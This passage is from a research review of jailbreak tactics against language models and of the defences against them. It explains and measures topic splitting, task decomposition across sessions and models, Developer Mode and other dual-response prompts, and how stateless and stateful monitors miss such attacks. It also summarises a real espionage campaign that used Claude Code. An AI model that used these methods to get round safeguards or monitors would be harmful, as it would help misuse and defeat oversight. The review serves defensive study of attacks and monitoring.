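On Wei's account, these requests pass mainly because the model's refusal training included few or no examples in their format. This explanation fits divided terms well, since ordinary users seldom write that way and Claude v1.3 was very vulnerable to them despite its strong safety training. It fits distractors less well because people often ask chatbots for several things at once, although developers may still have trained refusals mostly on single requests.

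Testing the account requires changing the format while keeping the meaning the same. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* applies this approach to a related question, comparing single-message attacks with multi-message attacks that have the same meaning.

Another possibility is that the harmless tasks dilute the signs of harm. Tian and Tandon put this into a formula. They use a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to give each task on its own a probability $\epsilon_i$ of being harmful, and define the score of a bundle of $k$ tasks as the average:

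$$r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\epsilon_i.$$

One harmful request scores 0.9975 alone. With one harmless task the average is 0.4988, and with three it is 0.2499. A bundle of $k$ tasks, of which one is obviously harmful and the rest are harmless, scores close to $1/k$. The aim is to match the average score of some larger mixture of tasks, so that the bundle reveals nothing new about the user's intentions. The chosen mixture is one-tenth harmful, so the score has to fall to about 0.10, which typically takes about nine harmless tasks.

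Their own results don't follow this pattern very well. The experiments never added more than five harmless tasks, and most of the successes on Qwen3-4B came with only one, when the score was still around a half. The formula also assumes that each task is scored separately and the scores are then averaged, and there is no reason to think that a language model judges a message that way. Unit 42 also found that extra topics didn't reliably help, which counts against simple dilution. Deceptive Delight worked less well after a fourth message, which gives dilution some support. The researchers suspect that by then the conversation contained enough unsafe text to trigger the model's safeguards.

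The remaining explanation is that models tend to finish a list they have started. A reply that already contains a motto and half an essay has a helpful opening, and in most text the next item on a list follows the last one. This resembles response priming, except that the model writes the opening itself by doing harmless work. It would explain why Wei's cancelled task was so much weaker than the essay. It can't be the full explanation, because the message with three poems also asked for plenty of harmless writing and achieved little. It also doesn't apply to a single request with a divided term, which has no list to finish.

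The two forms of topic splitting probably work for different reasons. The most convincing explanation for why dividing a term works is that the format is unfamiliar. The evidence on distractors is weaker, but it suggests that how the harmful item is built into the harmless work matters more than how much harmless work surrounds it.

### What would stop it

If the format is the problem, developers can add mixed and fragmented requests to safety training, but Wei and colleagues doubted that this would be enough. Claude v1.3 had learned to refuse harmful role play and still failed against other techniques, and attackers can combine techniques in more ways than a developer can anticipate. Wei and colleagues argued instead for "safety-capability parity", meaning that whatever checks a message should be about as capable as the model that answers it. For example, a filter that can't join the fragments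 of a word can't recognize the word. Parity is expensive to achieve because companies want fast filters and so usually make them much simpler than the models they protect.

A filter can counter dilution by scoring each item in a message separately and acting on the highest score. A harmful request that scores 0.9975 alone then keeps that score among fifty harmless ones. However, this method causes more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, it will flag about 10% of harmless messages that contain ten items. It also has to find the items, which is easy in a numbered list but much harder when the request is part of an essay or a story.

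Scoring items separately doesn't catch a harmful term that has been split up, because each fragment is harmless on its own. The filter would need to have a model restate the request in plain words, then judge the restatement. Kang and colleagues were pessimistic about filters that look only at the input. They compared the problem to predicting what a computer program will do, which in general is impossible without running it. The comparison seems too strong for a short chat message, since a model can join a few pieces of text before it decides whether to answer.

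The natural defence against a model's tendency to finish a list is to train it to skip the harmful item and complete the others. Such a reply already counted as a successful defence under Wei's labelling scheme. Checks partway through a reply, like those in Any-Depth Alignment, should also help, because the harmful item seldom comes first.

Screening the output can help whichever explanation is right. However the user disguises the request, the answer usually has to be readable to be useful, so a filter can look for harmful content there. But Kang's attacks got past both OpenAI's input and output filters, and Unit 42 warns that harmless text around the unsafe part can mislead a filter that reads the reply as a whole. A filter could instead judge the reply in sections, just as it could score the request item by item. If the user asks for the answer in code, the filter would also have to be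 able to read that code.

Unit 42 recommends content filters, clear limits on permitted topics in the developer's instructions, and safety reminders before and after the user's message. These precautions are sensible, but the study did not test any of them against Deceptive Delight.

Checking items one by one becomes riskier when software gathers text from several places. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of attacks on systems that act on a user's behalf, describes a job applicant who splits an instruction across the sections of a résumé. Each section looks harmless, and the instruction to rate the applicant highly takes effect only when the employer's screening software combines them. To catch the instruction, a filter would have to examine the combined text.

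## What happens when the pieces are sent as separate requests?

In decomposition, the attacker sends the pieces of a harmful task separately and combines the answers outside the service, so a filter never sees the whole request. A more accurate filter would not solve this, because a stateless safeguard is in effect a function $f(x)$ that returns "allow" or "block" based only on the current request $x$. A restaurant that judges each question separately can't distinguish an ordinary guest who asks how long a fruit cake needs in the oven from the customer who asks the same question to get the plum cake recipe. It could stop that customer only by refusing to answer that question for anyone. A stateful safeguard is a function $f(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ of all the requests it can connect, so it can treat a customer who has asked nine such questions differently from a guest who has asked one.

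### A capable model and a willing one

Much of the later work on decomposition builds on *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). David Glukhov and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that no system of refusals can guarantee safety if harmless answers can add up to a harmful one. Jones and colleagues credit this argument and extend it to attacks that use a second model.

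Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. An attacker can send the difficult part to a leading model, which would refuse the harmful part, and send the harmful part to a weak open-weight model, which couldn't do the difficult part. This requires no jailbreak, and the leading model may make the harm possible even while behaving exactly as its developer intended.

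The paper describes this as a game. At turn $n$, the attacker looks at all earlier outputs, then chooses a model $m_n$ from a set $\mathcal{M}$ and a prompt $x_n$. The model returns $o_n=m_n(x_n)$, and the attacker wins if $r(o_n)=1$, where $r$ marks the outputs the attacker wants. Ordinary red teaming is the special case where $\mathcal{M}$ contains only one model.

In the main experiment, the attacker wanted working code with a deliberate security flaw. The test used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and had the flaw. Alone, Llama 2 70B succeeded on 2.0% of the 300 tasks and Claude 3 Opus on none, but together they succeeded on 42.7%. When a single model did both parts of the divided task, Llama 2 70B succeeded on 3.3% and Claude 3 Opus on none, so dividing the task achieved very little without a second model.

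That pair of models showed the largest gain of the fifteen pairs tested. Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, already succeeded on 24.3% of the tasks alone, and adding Claude 3 Opus only doubled that. Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow as leading models improved, but they had little evidence for this. When they replaced Opus with Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, the success rate with Llama 2 70B was still 39.0%.

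The questions were at the level of an advanced programming class, so a current open-weight model could probably do both parts without help. To show that a protected model gives an attacker something new, a test needs tasks that open-weight models can't do.

### How much the protected model adds

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built such a test. The paper is a revised version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, which they released in June 2025. For a set of tasks $T$, they define "misuse uplift" as

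$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

the success rate of an attack that uses the protected model minus the rate of a weak, unprotected model working alone.

Existing test sets were unsuitable. Some contained many harmful tasks that weak models could already do. Others contained difficult questions that leading models didn't refuse, so those sets couldn't show whether an attack had evaded a safeguard. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in one well-known set on hazardous knowledge.

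The team had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidate questions and kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused to answer it, and two weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Only 50 biology questions passed, along with some on computer security. No expert confirmed the answers, so the "correct" answer is the one the capable models agreed on.

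The table shows how often the attacker reached the correct answer on the biology questions using each target model. The jailbreak column gives the best result from four automated jailbreaks, and the last column gives the result for the team's improved version of decomposition. Each attack could call the target model up to twelve times per question.

| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
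|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition did about as well as the best jailbreak on most models and far better on GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. Training a model to refuse more jailbreaks may therefore make decomposition more attractive by comparison, without making it any easier.

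The increase from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the attacker gains from GPT-5. These are multiple-choice questions and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so guessing would score higher than asking GPT-5 directly. The weak model scored at about chance. If each question has four options, like those in the set they were adapted from, chance is 25% and the real gain is about 25 percentage points.

GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions that the attack produced, so the decomposition evidently didn't make all of them appear harmless. The attack still succeeded about half the time.

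Brown and colleagues checked whether the gain came only from using more computation on each question. Splitting questions that the target model would answer gave worse results than asking them directly, so splitting helps only when the model would refuse the direct question.

### When the model can act

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven agents, which are models that can use tools, for example to query a database or send a message. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with records. The attacker needs the agent to change something in the workplace, not just write a fluent answer. Fixed rules check about three-quarters of the success criteria, such as whether a certain row now exists in a database. GPT-4o judged the rest, wholly or in part.

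Each agent received every task twice, once as a whole and once as a series of smaller instructions. To imitate an attacker who uses several accounts, the researchers cleared the conversation before each new instruction.

| | Whole task | Separate instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused, six agents | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
| Tasks completed, six agents | 2.8% or less | 42.7% to 68.3% |
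| Tasks refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Tasks completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from 2026. The agents refused individual instructions even less often than the table suggests, because a divided task counts as refused if the agent declined any part of it.

When agents didn't finish a divided task, the cause was usually an ordinary mistake. Refusals accounted for between 2.8% and 32.1% of these failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 finished fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, so the difference could disappear if developers make the larger models more efficient.

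The researchers ran the undivided tasks on a weak model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama with its refusals removed. It refused none of the tasks but could not complete any of them.

To check that the pieces were harmless, the team gave each one to three safety classifiers, which rated about 97% of them acceptable. The tasks had six pieces on average, so if each piece independently had a 3% chance of triggering a classifier, about 17% of tasks would contain at least one piece that did. The software that divided the tasks also kept telltale details out of the individual instructions, so the results measure the combined effect of dividing the tasks and disguising them.

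### Do larger models give more away?

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether larger models are more useful to an attacker who can already divide tasks. The study used 600 harmful aims, with five questions for each. One open model with its refusals removed prepared all the questions and combined all the answers, so only the model answering the questions varied.

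On average, the eight answering models fully answered 89.7% of the questions. DeepSeek's chat model refused outright most often, at 11.1%. GPT-5.2 refused outright only 1.8% of the time but partially refused another 19.2%. Partial refusals may protect less than they seem to, because a reply that withholds one detail can still contain other useful information.

Four judge models then compared the combined results two at a time and chose the one in each pair that offered more practical help. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, they often preferred the results from larger models. Because the judges only compared results with each other, a larger model can win consistently even when both results are poor. Agreement between some judges was also fairly low, and no human expert checked the material.

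Liao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let $R_n$ be the probability that a combination of $k$ answers from model $n$ is harmful, and $R^*$ the same probability for answers drawn from the ideal distribution that training tries to reproduce. Let $\Delta_n$ be the average KL divergence between the two distributions for a single answer. Then

$$|R_n-R^*|\le\sqrt{\frac{k\,\Delta_n}{2}}.$$

In the proof, the divergences of the $k$ independent answers add up to $k\Delta_n$, and combining the answers cannot increase this total. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the two distributions. If the training data contain the scattered ingredients of something harmful, a model that imitates the data more closely will have a risk closer to the one already in the data.

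The theorem doesn't show that the risk rises with size, as the researchers acknowledge. Its bound is also very loose in practice. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once $k\Delta_n$ reaches 2. With five answers, it is informative only if $\Delta_n$, the divergence over a whole answer, is below 0.4. For a 200-token answer, that is an average of 0.002 per token, which is probably a much closer match than real models achieve. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

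### The GTG-1002 campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real spying operation that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

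According to Anthropic, the group's software split complex attacks into technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers presented these to Claude as routine requests, and Claude carried them out without access to the wider malicious context.

Besides splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks, the attackers claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. Its account includes no prompts and doesn't compare attempts with and without the role play, so it is unclear whether the harmless-looking tasks would have been enough on their own. Still, the case shows that capable attackers use decomposition in real attacks.

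The evidence for stateful monitoring is also modest but encouraging. Anthropic states that the sustained attack eventually triggered detection, though it doesn't specify the signals. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, a pattern visible only when many requests are examined together. A patient attacker who asked only a few questions would leave much less evidence.

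### Monitors that read a whole conversation

Separate requests are easiest to connect when they are in the same conversation. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to assess the conversation so far before each reply. The model first lists which of eleven signs of manipulation it finds, such as claims of authority or gradual escalation. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, and scores each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether the model answers normally, answers with caution or declines.

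The two readings are meant to keep the model from refusing everything that sounds sensitive. A nurse and a poisoner might ask the same opening question about a medicine, and a model that considers only the hostile reading would refuse both.

The researchers tested TRACE against seven automated attacks that spread a harmful aim over a conversation. Training the model with TRACE reduced the average success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%, while STAIR, the best of six other defences, reduced it to 31.4%. Five of the seven attacks had also supplied training examples, which probably helped, but TRACE kept the other two to 20.0% and 19.2%. The same training reduced the average on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

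TRACE still complied with 93.3% of harmless requests that sound sensitive, about the same as the original model and far above STAIR's 53.1%. Its main drawback is that the assessment adds about 250 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations, which raises the company's costs and makes the user wait longer. An attacker who knows the eleven signs might also learn to avoid them.

On the first turn of an attack, the model detected signs of manipulation only 4% of the time and answered normally 97% of the time. By the seventh turn, it detected them 85% of the time and declined 76% of the time. The method relies on evidence accumulating over a conversation, which can't happen if an attacker sends each piece in a new conversation, because every request is then a first turn.

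### Monitors that compare conversations

A service can also examine everything that one account has asked. Brown and colleagues measured how much this helps using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.

The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of divided tasks when it classified requests one at a time. After the team trained it on examples of the same attacks, which real defenders seldom have, the scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76.

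The simplest way to add memory is to have the monitor read an account's most recent requests. This fails if the account has also sent enough ordinary requests to push the suspicious ones out of view. Brown's team instead kept the 30 most suspicious requests from the account's whole history and had a model judge them together. The score improved only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge. A more capable model seems better at identifying what a set of requests has in common. Large numbers of ordinary requests still caused many more false alarms with every monitor the team tried.

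*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were just given more of the history missed the task, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

Liao and colleagues propose that a service store past requests, search them for the $K$ closest matches to each new request, and have a second model judge the whole group. They trained a small search model to group requests by aim, because ordinary search software looks for similar subjects and can miss requests that serve the same purpose. For example, a question about the fruit a kitchen buys in autumn and another about oven times share little vocabulary, but the same customer may need both answers for the same purpose.

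In a test on reworded requests, this model's ten closest matches included 65% of the related pieces, compared with 59% for a general model more than 25 times larger. The judge recognized more harmful requests when it received more matches. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the share rose from about 50% with one match to 77% with five.

A larger test added 50,000 requests from real chatbot users. The closest match was a related piece 96% of the time, so the volume of unrelated traffic caused little difficulty. Similar requests with different aims were a serious obstacle, and the figure fell to 77% when the researchers added five of them for every request they tested. In the hardest version, the search models found a related piece first for 88% to 96% of the harmless requests but only 51% to 62% of the harmful ones.

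An attacker may also use multiple accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who can create new accounts at will on a service with tens of thousands of users, and who has each account ask an agent for one harmless-looking part of the task. One defence is to group similar transcripts from different accounts and inspect the suspicious groups more closely. Sun and colleagues adapted this defence for their own tests, but when attackers could use identities that the service could not connect, none of the defences they tested reliably stopped the attackers without blocking too many honest requests.

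### The base-rate problem

Attackers are rare among the users of a popular service, and this makes even an accurate monitor hard to use. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. Its monitor catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It then flags 90 attackers and 9,999 honest users, and the probability that a flagged account belongs to an attacker is

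$$\frac{0.9\times100}{0.9\times100+0.01\times999{,}900}=\frac{90}{10{,}089}\approx0.9\%.$$

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged account, one screening takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A service that banned every flagged account automatically would lose about 111 honest customers for each attacker it removed.

The false alarm rate matters far more here than the share of attackers caught. Raising that share from 90% to 100% adds only ten attackers to the list. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% reduces the number of honest users on it from about 10,000 to 100, so nearly half of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. But a service usually lowers its false alarm rate by requiring stronger evidence before flagging anyone, which lets more attackers through. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore treats the share of attacks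 caught at a chosen false alarm rate as a key measure of a monitor.

Published results can look better than they would in practice because test sets contain so many attacks. In Liao's test with five matches, the judge, Llama-3.1-8B, recognized 77% of the harmful requests, and 91% of the requests it flagged were harmful. If half the requests in such a test are harmful, these figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, nearly all the alarms would be false on a service where almost every request is harmless.

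Running a second monitor on only the flagged accounts can help. With the same error rates, it would leave 81 attackers and about 100 honest users flagged if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. The two monitors' mistakes would probably be correlated, though. For instance, a professional who tests clients' computer security is likely to trigger both monitors for the same reasons.

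False alarms also accumulate over time. If a service repeats the screening every month and each honest user has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, about 11% of honest users will have had at least one after a year.

How many alarms a service can tolerate depends on what it does with them. Raising 10,000 alarms to find 90 people who intend serious harm may be reasonable if each alarm leads only to a closer automated check, but it would be unacceptable if each alarm closed an account.

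### Bans, stored conversations and honest users

Companies usually close an account once they are confident it is being misused. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over ten days of investigation, and also notified the affected organisations and the authorities. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found 832 accounts that had broken its rules on cyber misuse, and the company banned them. That total gives some idea of how much enforcement takes place, but not of what share of attackers the company caught, because nobody knows how many it missed.

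A ban has limited effect on decomposition. It can't take back the answers the attacker already has, and the attacker may open another account or turn to another company. A service can make new accounts harder to open by requiring proof of identity, but some honest people have good reasons to avoid giving it. Companies can also warn each other. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate, about the operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Even with such sharing, no outsider sees the whole attack in the arrangement Jones's team described, because the openly harmful step takes place on the attacker's own machine.

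Every stateful defence that works across conversations also requires the service to keep and search what people have written. Some companies already store conversations so their chatbots can remember users, so the technical change may be small. The privacy risk is still considerable, because people ask chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and a record of those questions would do serious damage if it leaked or if a government demanded it. Liao's team lists consent, retention, access control and auditing as unresolved problems. It presents its method as a way to decide what deserves a closer look and does not claim that it is ready to deploy.

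Memory also creates a new kind of mistake. A monitor that combines unrelated requests may infer a purpose the user never had. Over a year, someone who writes crime novels, keeps bees and has just lost a job could ask questions that look alarming together. A stateless safeguard would assess each question separately and probably allow them all.

False alarms also affect some honest users much more than others, which an overall rate can hide. Sun's team counts blocked requests separately for honest users whose questions resemble the pieces of an attack and for everyone else. Suppose that 2% of honest requests resemble attack pieces, and that a monitor blocks 20% of these but only 0.1% of other honest requests. It would block about 0.5% of honest requests overall, but one in five of those that resemble attack pieces, which might come from security engineers or biology students. These users would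 have little idea why they were blocked, since there was nothing wrong with the question they had just asked.

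## Why would a model asked for two replies give one it should refuse?

A dual-response request asks a question the model would refuse and demands at least two labelled answers to it. In the restaurant example, the customer asks the chatbot how two waiters, one discreet and one a gossip, would answer a question about the plum cake recipe. The chatbot can have the discreet waiter decline to share the recipe, but it also has to write an answer for the gossip or leave the task half finished.

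Pavlova and colleagues explain this tactic the same way they explain topic splitting. They say the acceptable reply makes the whole message look as though it follows the rules. Alternatively, the model may treat the second reply as somebody else's words. Models learn from a great many novels, which are full of characters who say things their authors never would.

The format could also lead the model to comply. Once a reply contains the heading "Discreet waiter" and a tactful paragraph, the most likely continuation is the other heading and a paragraph in the other voice. This would be response priming with a longer opening, most of which the model writes itself without producing anything harmful.

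Under the PIAtlas rules of Damianakis and Psounis, pairing a good bot with a bad bot would count as a persona and probably also as a forced format. These categories fit the second and third explanations better than the GOAT paper's label, distraction, does.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a tester changes one feature of the request.

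| Change to the request | If the acceptable reply provides cover | If the character matters | If the format matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only for the gossip's answer | Success falls | Little change | Success falls |
| Label the answers "short" and "full" instead of naming waiters | Little change | Success falls | Little change |
| Ask for the gossip's answer first | Little change | Little change | Success falls |

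The last row follows from the finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's output. If the gossip speaks second, the forbidden material starts well after those tokens.

Neither Pavlova's team nor Wei's ran this comparison, though anyone with an open-weight model could do so with few resources. The other evidence is indirect. Large surveys of known jailbreaks don't fill the gap, because public jailbreaks usually combine several tactics. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested 70 of them on 15 open-weight models.

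### Developer Mode asked for two replies

The best historical measurements come from Wei and colleagues' tests of Developer Mode. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), which takes most of its attacks from their study, prints part of the prompt, in which the user tells the model to answer everything in two paragraphs, one written normally and one as Developer Mode. Wei's team probably used the same wording, in which case they measured a dual-response attack without calling it one. Developer Mode is also a more direct ancestor of the tactic than its variant with a rant.

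The table shows the share of Wei's 32 harmful requests that each model answered. It includes AIM and Evil Confidant, from the same website, for comparison because their descriptions mention a character but no second, normal reply.

| Jailbreak | What it asks for | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer Mode | A normal reply and a Developer Mode reply | 53% | 0% | 78% |
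| Developer Mode with rant | A disapproving rant, then the answer | 50% | 9% | 97% |
| AIM | An answer in character | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Evil Confidant | An answer in character | 0% | 0% | 66% |

AIM worked better than Developer Mode on both OpenAI models, so a prompt that gives the model a character can work at least as well without also asking for an acceptable reply. However, the two prompts differ in length and wording as well as in the number of replies they ask for, and the results for Evil Confidant show how much such details matter.

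The Claude results also favour the character explanation. Anthropic had probably trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Developer Mode never worked on it, while a single message with harmless distractors worked nearly half the time. But Developer Mode was famous by then, so Anthropic may also have trained the model on that jailbreak itself.

Claude answered a harmless test question about unicorns under Developer Mode, but not under AIM or Evil Confidant. Perhaps this was because Developer Mode also asked for a normal reply, where an ordinary answer would fit, but a single question is weak evidence for that explanation.

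Two later studies removed or weakened parts of persona jailbreaks. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) examined a jailbreak that worked across three models and found that it became less effective when the researchers weakened its persona, its ban on refusals or its demand for detail. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2025), removing the fictional setting and character generally lowered success on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max. Both results show that characters help jailbreaks in general, but not that they are the reason dual response works.

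### The "involuntary jailbreak"

*Involuntary Jailbreak* (Guo, Li and Kankanhalli, 2025) comes closest to testing the cover explanation. Its prompt contains no harmful request. It asks the model to invent ten questions that a model would normally refuse and answer them in detail, then invent ten harmless questions and refuse those. The model must also label each question by whether it should be refused. The prompt therefore asks for both answers and refusals, but reverses which questions normally receive each.

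The researchers sent the message to each model 100 times. Leading models of mid-2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and GPT-4.1, typically gave at least one unsafe answer in more than 90 of the 100 attempts. They then removed the harmless half of the message. The table shows the average number of unsafe answers per attempt, out of ten.

| Model | With the harmless half | Without it |
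|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.24 | 8.22 |
| Grok 4 | 8.09 | 9.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.07 | 8.24 |

Success rates fell noticeably only for GPT-4.1 and rose for Grok 4, though they should have fallen for all three models if the attack had needed the harmless half as cover. But this is a weak test of dual response. The harmless questions came with refusals, which may provide less cover than helpful answers would. The message also included abstract notation and a ban on the usual words of refusal, and the attack already succeeded eight or nine times out of ten, so a harmless half could add little.

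The labels are more informative. For Grok 4, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5, the number of unsafe answers closely matched the number of questions the model itself had labelled as deserving a refusal. These models could evidently identify the harmful questions and answered them anyway, much as Kwon found with prefilled replies. If acceptable material helps an attack on such models, it probably doesn't work by hiding the harm from them, though it could still hide the harm from a separate filter that looks for suspicious words.

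Some weaker models failed to produce unsafe answers because they couldn't follow the instructions. GPT-4.1-mini tended to confuse the safe questions with the unsafe ones, and Llama 3.3-70B wrote only safe ones. This fits the format explanation, since a format can influence only a model that can follow it. Guo's team does not establish the cause, but suggests that solving the notation may distract models from their safety training.

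None of these studies reports a success rate for dual response alone on a current model. The character explanation has the most support, though most of that evidence is old or indirect. The format explanation is plausible but nearly untested.

### Opposite intent

An opposite intent attack spreads the two contrasting replies over two turns. If the attacker asks the model to reverse a refusal, "I can't share the recipe" becomes "I can share the recipe". That sentence reveals none of the recipe, but it opens the reply by agreeing to the request. This version resembles response priming, except that the model writes the opening by inverting its own words.

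Reversing an acceptable answer suits opinions better than facts. A glowing review of the restaurant has an obvious opposite, but a recipe doesn't.

If the format explains dual response, opposite intent should be the weaker tactic, because its second request starts a new reply, and the start of a reply is where the model is most likely to refuse. But a filter that checks only the latest message receives just a harmless editing instruction. Pavlova and colleagues report no success rate for either tactic alone, so their results don't show which is stronger.

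One conversation in the GOAT paper uses both tactics. The attacker model wanted a propaganda poem from GPT-3.5. On its third turn it asked for two poems, one by a soldier who believed in the cause and one by a historian looking back in sorrow. It then asked for the opposite of the historian's poem. GPT-3.5 wrote that too, but added that the new perspective was dangerous and morally wrong. The example shows how the tactics can be combined, but it doesn't show that either was necessary, because GPT-3.5 had been writing propaganda since the first turn.

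### Grading a reply with two halves

GPT-3.5's reversed poem is also hard to score because the reply contains both the propaganda and a condemnation of it. Dual-response attacks are designed to produce such mixed replies. Wei's labelling rules are careful, but they don't explicitly cover a reply that refuses in one paragraph and complies in the next.

Suppose the plum cake has eight ingredients, and a judge scores a text by the share of them it gives with the correct amounts. The owner counts a score of 0.5 or more as a leak. Here are three possible replies:

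- In reply A, the discreet waiter declines and the gossip gives six ingredients with their amounts.
- In reply B, the discreet waiter declines and the gossip talks scandalously about the cook, but says nothing about the cake.
- In reply C, the discreet waiter lists all eight ingredients without amounts, and the gossip lists eight amounts in the same order without saying what they are for.

| Reply | Average of the halves | Worse half | Both halves read together |
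|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375, no leak | 0.75, leak | 0.75, leak |
| B | 0, no leak | 0, no leak | 0, no leak |
| C | 0, no leak | 0, no leak | 1, leak |

A judge that forms an overall impression may do something like averaging, and would then pass reply A. A program that searches for phrases of refusal would pass it too, because the discreet waiter did refuse. The opposite mistake is possible with reply B, where a judge that reacts to tone might report a leak because the gossip sounds so indiscreet. Reply C is a warning against grading only the halves. The safest score is the highest of the three:

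$$s=\max(s_1,\,s_2,\,s_{\text{both}}),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the halves and $s_{\text{both}}$ is the score of everything the reply reveals when read as one text.

The unit of grading can also change published results in the other direction. Guo's team had a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, grade each answer separately, then counted an attempt as successful if at least one of its ten answers was unsafe. By that measure, leading models typically failed more than 90% of the time. However, 601 of Claude Opus 4.1's 1,000 individual answers were unsafe. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the model had almost never refused.

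Which request the judge sees also matters. Shukla and colleagues have their judge compare each reply with the original harmful request, because the jailbroken version may disguise its purpose. For a dual response, the judge therefore checks whether either waiter revealed the recipe, not whether the chatbot played two waiters convincingly. The judge still has to read the whole reply, and the paper doesn't report how accurate the judge is on mixed replies. None of the other studies here measured how often such replies mislead a judge.

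### Refusing one half

Grading a mixed reply this way also suggests a defence. The chatbot can write the discreet waiter's answer and decline to write the gossip's, or a filter can remove the gossip's answer before the customer sees it. None of the studies discussed here tested this defence against dual-response attacks. An attacker could make the two answers harder to separate by asking the waiters to alternate sentences, and checking more pieces also means more false alarms.

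Training could help as well, but the recovery training by Qi's team may not transfer, because a dual response starts acceptably and turns harmful only later. The model would also need examples of completing the first part and refusing the second.

Guo's team found that some chat websites, including those of DeepSeek and OpenAI, seemed to check the finished output. The sites displayed a complete reply and removed it a few seconds later if it was unsafe. This check catches a harmful second half regardless of why the model wrote it, but a quick user can copy the text before it disappears.

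Refusing every request for contrasting replies would be a mistake, even though it would be simpler. A student preparing for a debate needs the case for each side, and an editor may want a blunt version of a letter next to a polite one. Developers train models on pairs of replies in which one is better than the other, so a person or a model has to write the worse one. In most of these pairs neither reply is harmful, so a system that grades each reply separately would allow them.

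Guo's team also tested OpenAI's o1 and o3, which resisted the team's message. When the researchers removed the harmful half, both models still often refused. Guo's team calls this over-refusal, and it looks like a reaction to the form of the message. But the remaining half contained an instruction to refuse harmless questions, so the models may have been following it in some of those cases.

Safety research is the hardest case, because a team training a model to refuse may need examples of both harmful and good replies. Guo's team recommends its method as a cheap way to collect them. But attackers can claim the same purpose. One of Wei's attacks asked for inappropriate requests and responses, supposedly to train a classifier, and it worked on GPT-4 for 53% of the harmful requests. Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers to it, but also failed to answer the harmless question about unicorns in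 that format. A service that wants to help real safety researchers would do better to verify their identity than to rely on the wording of their requests.

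## How do automated testers use these tactics?

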